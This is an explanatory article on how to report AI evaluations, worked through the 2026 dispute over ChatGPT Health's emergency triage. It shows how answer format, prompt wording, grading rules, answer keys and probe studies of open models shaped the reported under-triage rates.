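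One remedy is to record the plan before testing, so that evaluators can't adjust their predictions to fit the results. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose a protocol for registering evaluations in advance and reporting them. The list below combines the international network's advice with what a reader needs to check the rival explanations:

- the claim, its conditions, and the result that would have counted against it
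- the rival explanations, what each predicted, and which ones the tests did not rule out
- the model version, provider, prompts, reasoning effort, token limit, tools and harness, and whether safeguards were on
- how many prompts and settings the evaluators tried, how much time they spent, and which questions they used for tuning
- the number of attempts per question, and how the evaluators combined them into a score
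- the number of refusals, filter blocks, cut-off replies and unreadable answers
- the grading method, and its error rates against careful human grading
- the score in each format, with its chance level and margin of error
- the full logs, or a reason for withholding them

For the recipe example, a short version might read: "The model scaled 84% of 200 recipes correctly (margin of error 5 points) when answering in its own words, with room to write out its working and no tools. People graded every answer. The evaluators chose the prompt from five candidates using separate questions. There were no refusals or cut-off replies. On the same 200 questions, the model scored 45% when it had to choose from four options and reply with one letter."

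## A worked case: chatbots and medical triage

A dispute over ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, shows why reporting such details matters. In February 2026, researchers reported that the service often failed to tell people with medical emergencies to go to hospital. They also published their prompts and the service's replies, so others could repeat the test with different answer formats. Over the following months, the argument shifted from whether chatbots recognise emergencies to what the test had measured.

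### Where the 52% came from

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing its triage, or how it judges how urgently a person needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They used 60 vignettes (short descriptions of patients), two for each of 30 medical scenarios. One version included test results and examination findings, and the other gave only symptoms and history.

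They sent each vignette in 16 variants, which made 960 prompts. The variants changed the patient's race and gender, and added or left out an obstacle to getting care and a remark such as a friend playing down the symptoms. Every prompt asked for a short explanation, a confidence rating and one of four letters:

- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: book an appointment for the coming weeks
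- C: get medical attention within 24–48 hours
- D: leave for the emergency room immediately

The prompt also told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

Three physicians set the answer key from published guidelines and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90). Half the vignettes had a single right answer, and the other half accepted either of two adjacent answers, such as C or D for suspected appendicitis. On the single-answer vignettes, ChatGPT Health chose the right answer 35% of the time when that answer was A, 93% when it was B, 77% when it was C and 48% when it was D. It therefore under-triaged 52% of the emergencies (D), recommending less urgent care than the key required.

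That figure is based on four vignettes, because only two scenarios had D as the single right answer. These were a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin. The table shows how many of the 16 replies to each vignette were too low.

| Emergency | With test results | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
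| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Together these make 33 of 64 replies. The 16 variants of a vignette are nearly the same case, so the 64 replies are much weaker evidence about emergencies in general than replies about 64 different patients would be. With one condition at 88% and the other at 16%, adding a third could have changed the average a lot.

While revising the paper, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health triaged these correctly in all 128 replies. Adding these to the original 64 replies would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither rate is an estimate of how often the service would miss a real emergency, because the researchers did not draw their cases at random from real ones.

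The textbook cases rule out the explanation that ChatGPT Health avoids the letter D. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how a condition is likely to develop. Two scenarios fit that conclusion but are too few to establish it. The requirement to answer with a letter, the wording of the prompt, the ban on questions or the answer key could still explain the failures.

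ChatGPT under-triaged in more than half of its replies about two emergencies, and in about 5% of all 960 replies. Some news coverage made the result sound broader. Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* told British doctors that the chatbot had under-triaged more than half of the cases it saw.

### Objections from a reviewer and from OpenAI

According to the study's peer review file, one reviewer doubted that patients would write such prompts, suggested letting the chatbot answer openly, and questioned a major claim based on four vignettes. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that forcing the chatbot to answer with a letter makes the scoring reproducible and leaves less to interpretation. They acknowledged that they had tried only one prompt template, and they listed the forced letter as a limitation.

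They also argued that 52% was probably a lower bound, because real patients give less complete information than a vignette does. But a chatbot can ask a real patient about an important symptom they left out, which this prompt forbade. Such questions could lower the figure, and the study gives no way to tell whether that effect would be larger than the effect of missing information.

OpenAI made a similar objection. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it so far. The test did leave out such conversations, but that doesn't show that the service does better in them.

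### A first test of the answer format

In March 2026, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera attributed the failures to the test format in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They could not get ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested five other models through the companies' programming interfaces, using 17 scenarios of their own. In one experiment, they gave each model the same asthma case 50 times, requiring it to answer with a letter in 25 runs and letting it answer freely in the other 25. Two language models then judged which level of care each free answer recommended. The table shows how often the models recommended emergency care.

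| Model | Forced letter | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

The first three models seem to have had an ability that the forced-letter format masked. They could recognise that the patient needed emergency care, so a lack of medical knowledge does not explain their low scores when they had to answer with a letter. A bias against the letter A does not explain the scores either, because emergency care was option A on this scale and all five models chose it every time for a patient with ketoacidosis.

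But it was one case in one wording, and the same paper shows that the wording mattered too. When the researchers cut the asthma case down to what a patient might type in a brief message, all five models chose emergency care in five out of five attempts, even with a forced letter. When they wrote a longer version in everyday language, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from five out of five to zero. A forced letter therefore caused trouble only with certain combinations of wording and model.

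Across all 17 scenarios, accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style instructions and 70.1% without them. The second setup removed both the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) and the requirement to answer with a letter, so the comparison cannot show which change raised accuracy.

The researchers also tested Ramaswamy and colleagues' own prompts for the symptom-only versions of the two emergencies, in all 16 variants of each. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so for only 7 of 16 asthma prompts and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis prompts. This reversed the pattern in the table. Claude was right on 13 of the 16 prompts without the remark meant to sway it, but on only 3 of the 16 with it. When the researchers removed the answer instructions from the original prompts, some models improved and others got worse. The March title was already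 stronger than these results supported.

### The original cases in four formats

The later version of the paper added a better-controlled experiment. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models all 60 of the original vignettes. They also rewrote each vignette as a message a patient might send, keeping the medical facts, and a clinician checked the rewrites. They paired each wording with each of the two kinds of answer, making four formats, so they could vary the wording and the kind of answer separately.

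| Format | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact original prompt, with a letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, answer instructions removed | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient wording, forced letter | 84.4% | 21% |

In March, patient-style messages with free answers had scored 6.4 points higher than the exam format, but now they scored 3.1 points lower. Free answers lowered the score by about one point with the original wording and by almost six with the patient wording. The patient wording with a forced letter gave the best score of the four combinations, so the models did not have general trouble with patients' language.

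Fraile Navarro and colleagues offer three reasons for the reversal. Two are differences between the studies. Some of the March messages left out measurements, while the new ones kept every fact, and the March comparison changed two things at once. The third reason applies to both studies. A judge had to convert each free answer to a letter, while a program read forced letters directly. The conversion causes more problems when the answers are conditional or fall between two letters.

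The emergency column needs the same caution as the original 52%, because both come from the same four vignettes. The next table shows how many of 12 replies (six models, two runs each) recommended going to the emergency department now. Where two numbers appear, the two judges disagreed.

| Vignette | Exact original prompt | Patient wording, free answer | Patient wording, forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|
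| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |

More than half of the rise from 21% to 50% comes from a single vignette, ketoacidosis without test results. Performance on the symptom-only asthma case was poor in every format, so the answer format does not explain that failure.

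The six models' 17% and ChatGPT Health's 52% come from different sets of prompts, so they don't show that the service was much worse. The six models saw only the plainest variant of each vignette, with no swaying remark and no obstacle to care. ChatGPT Health missed one of those same four prompts, which is compatible with a rate of 17% but also with almost any other rate. Most of its 33 misses came from variants that the six models did not face in this experiment.

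### How "be seen today" became a miss

All the free answers that counted as under-triage on these vignettes received a C. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically wrote that the symptoms looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. For asthma without test results, they wrote that the patient should go to urgent care or the emergency department within hours.

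The scale has no letter for "today", because C means seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours and D means going to the emergency room now. The researchers had told the judges to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if things got worse or a test came back high, so the judges recorded C. When the same models had to answer the same ketoacidosis message with one letter, they chose D every time.

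This is the problem of short scales again, with a grading rule added. Forcing models to answer with a letter made them look better here than their free answers did, whereas in the March asthma experiment it made models that recommended emergency care look as if they had missed the emergency.

By a keyword count, 60% of the 720 free-text answers were conditional, meaning that they made more urgent care depend on something the model did not know, and 37% asked the patient a question. On the four emergency vignettes, 34 of 48 answers were conditional. A judge who has to reduce a conditional answer to one letter must discard part of it.

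A clinician reviewed a small sample of the answers, chosen to include many difficult cases, and rated 20 of 23 as safe. The sample included one free answer to each of the two symptom-only emergencies. The clinician agreed that both answers meant C, so the judges had not misread them, and considered C appropriate and safe for both. But the clinician disagreed with the answer key. On the difficult cases, their own choice matched it less than half the time, and they did not think the asthma patient clearly needed D.

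One clinician's view of a hand-picked sample cannot overturn an answer key that three physicians agreed on. But those three worked from the same collected guidelines and all co-wrote the study, so their agreement is not fully independent. The vignettes add to the doubt, because Ramaswamy and colleagues made the symptom-only versions by removing the test results and keeping the same right answer. Someone with known type 1 diabetes would usually have a glucose reading to hand, so the ketoacidosis case without one is rather artificial.

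Fraile Navarro and colleagues narrowed their title and conclusions to what their experiment shows, which is that the score depends on the format. The March title had said that the failures come from the format rather than from the model. The experiment does not show this, because each format produced a new reply, so a difference between formats combines differences in what the model recommended with differences in how the researchers scored it.

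To separate what the chatbot can do from how it was made to answer, an evaluator could take replies that contain both a letter and an explanation, hide the letter, and have clinicians grade the explanation alone. The replies from ChatGPT Health would suit this, because the original prompt asked for both. In the few replies that Ramaswamy and colleagues quote, which are selected examples, the explanation agrees with the letter C and does not look like emergency advice. In one, the chatbot tells the asthma patient that the attack "doesn't appear immediately life-threatening" but needs prompt reassessment.

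The four formats may not show the best the models can do, either. In a further trial, the researchers put a long instruction before the patient's message, telling the model to reason like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon it needs treatment. GPT-5.3 Instant then scored 90.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 66.7%. Each model answered each vignette only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

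### Other chatbots and other emergencies

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, ran the identical benchmark on OpenEvidence, a service for physicians that looks up medical literature. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, according to Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. All of its misses were on symptom-only prompts. So the original format alone does not produce a miss rate near 52%. The system matters as well, though this comparison also rests on the same four vignettes.

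Weilnhammer and colleagues ran their own test of 15 chatbots on 112 psychiatric vignettes with a similar four-level scale, which gives some idea of whether the findings extend beyond asthma and ketoacidosis. The chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies when they had to answer with a letter, and 3.8% when asked for one sentence of advice that included its timing. The format made little difference here, possibly because a single sentence with a stated time leaves less room for conditional plans and is therefore easier to convert to a letter.

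Their chatbots mostly made the opposite mistake, choosing a letter that was too urgent in 97% of their wrong answers. The researchers found that the chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in much the same way but drew the boundaries between levels in different places, so in signal detection terms they differed more in bias than in sensitivity. Adjusting each chatbot's boundaries improved its accuracy on reworded messages about the same cases. But the boundary is part of the advice a patient gets, so a chatbot that ranks every case correctly still gives some patients the wrong recommendation if it sends too many or too few people to hospital.

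### Looking inside three open models

These experiments compare only a model's inputs and outputs, so they don't show whether the answer format changes how the model reads the case or only how it turns that reading into an answer. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) examined this question in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, using three smaller models whose internal activations they could inspect. They used the same 60 vignettes and kept the patient's message identical in both formats. They also repeated the forced-letter test with each of the 23 other ways to assign the four options to the letters.

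| Model | Forced letter | Free answer | Forced letter, options shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55% | 72% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 82% | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75% | 68% | 73% |

Forcing the models to answer with a letter hurt the smallest one and helped the other two, although Qwen3-8B's difference could easily be due to chance. When the options were shuffled, the models chose the same recommendation in most orders even though its letter changed, which rules out a simple preference for one letter.

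For Gemma 3 4B, shuffling nearly closed the gap between the formats. In the original order, the model had picked "see my doctor in the next few weeks" in all 14 cases where only its free answer was right. Something about that layout led it to choose that recommendation, though it did not favour the letter B itself. For the other two models, a gap of about five to seven points remained after shuffling, so the layout was not the main cause. Conditional answers did not explain those gaps either, since the judges agreed that an answer was conditional in at most four of the 60 cases per model.

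The researchers then trained probes to tell whether D was an acceptable answer for each case. On the activations from the patient's message, the probes reached an AUC between 0.95 and 1.00, with no significant difference between formats. Averaged over the formats, the AUC at the last token before the answer fell to about 0.87 in Gemma 3 4B, 0.82 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.50 in Qwen3-8B, where the probe detected urgency no better than chance.

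Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues think this supports the view that the format affects the model when it selects an answer, not when it reads the case. The evidence is weaker than it looks, for three reasons.

The match between formats on the patient's message results mostly from the order of the prompt. These models process text from left to right, and the answer instructions came after the message, so they could not affect the activations on it, as the researchers acknowledge. Putting the instructions first and repeating the urgency probe would test whether the format changes how a model processes the case.

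The weakening before the answer also occurred in both formats. In Gemma 3 12B, the AUC was 0.84 with a forced letter and 0.80 with a free answer. Because the weakening was similar in both formats, it cannot by itself explain why their scores differ.

The probes could also have done well by identifying the scenario instead of the urgency. Each scenario appears twice, with and without test results. The researchers held out one vignette at a time, which would leave the other version among the training examples. Holding out both versions together would prevent this.

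Other measurements do suggest that the errors arise at the answer stage. The researchers looked for internal features that respond to medical text, and found that these were active on the patient's message but inactive just before the model had to answer with a letter. The features most active at that point mainly responded to the answer instructions. But when the researchers altered the features most closely tied to the format in Gemma 3 4B, at most two of its 60 answers changed. They therefore found features that vary with the format, but did not show that any of them causes the errors.

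Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, found the same difficulty in a test without answer options. Qwen 2.5 7B recognised only 45% of 144 hazardous cases in its free answers, while a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98. Their most successful change to the activations corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. The model never had to choose a letter, so a forced choice cannot explain the misses, but some may be grading errors, because a keyword search graded the answers.

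The 98% and 45% figures are also different measures, the first an AUC and the second a hit rate. The model wrongly raised an alarm in 16% of harmless cases. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, a 45% hit rate with 16% false alarms corresponds to an AUC of about 0.73, which is the fairer figure to compare with 0.98.

Even the AUC of 0.98 may overstate how well the probe detects hazards. Physicians wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of those were hazardous. The other 200 were real patient messages, and only 12 of those were hazardous. A probe that only distinguished physicians' writing from patients' would reach an AUC of about 0.83. The model may well contain information about danger that it does not use, but this experiment does not establish how much.

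### What nobody has tested

None of these studies tested ChatGPT Health with free answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the service in one format, and the later experiments tested other models. The model behind the service appears in the original study log as "gpt-5-mini thinking", a smaller model related to the GPT-5.2 that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used. If GPT-5.2 recognises an emergency when it answers freely, that is only indirect evidence about ChatGPT Health. The difference in results could come from the model, OpenAI's instructions to it or the format.

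It may no longer be possible to find out, because the service has changed. In June, OpenAI said its free default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, performed about as well as its best models on the company's own health tests (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). In July, it announced Health in ChatGPT, a dedicated space for sharing medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*). A new test would measure these products rather than the one from January.

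The larger gap is the lack of conversation, since every experiment described here graded the chatbot's first reply, even when that reply contained a question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance. If the chatbot asks for a glucose reading, the evaluator supplies the one in the script and grades the advice only after the chatbot has had a chance to use the reading. The same facts are then available to every chatbot, but only if it asks for them.

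The existing vignettes hint at what might happen on a second turn. Given only symptoms, the six models told the ketoacidosis patient to check glucose and ketones. When the vignette included the results, a glucose of 320 and high ketones, all 12 free answers recommended going to the emergency department immediately. A patient who took the readings and reported them would therefore probably have got the right advice on the second turn. The asthma vignette is less encouraging, because even with the test results only 7 or 8 of the 12 free answers recommended the emergency department. Scripted patients, who always reply, also can't show how often a real patient may read "get seen today", feel a little better and close the chat.
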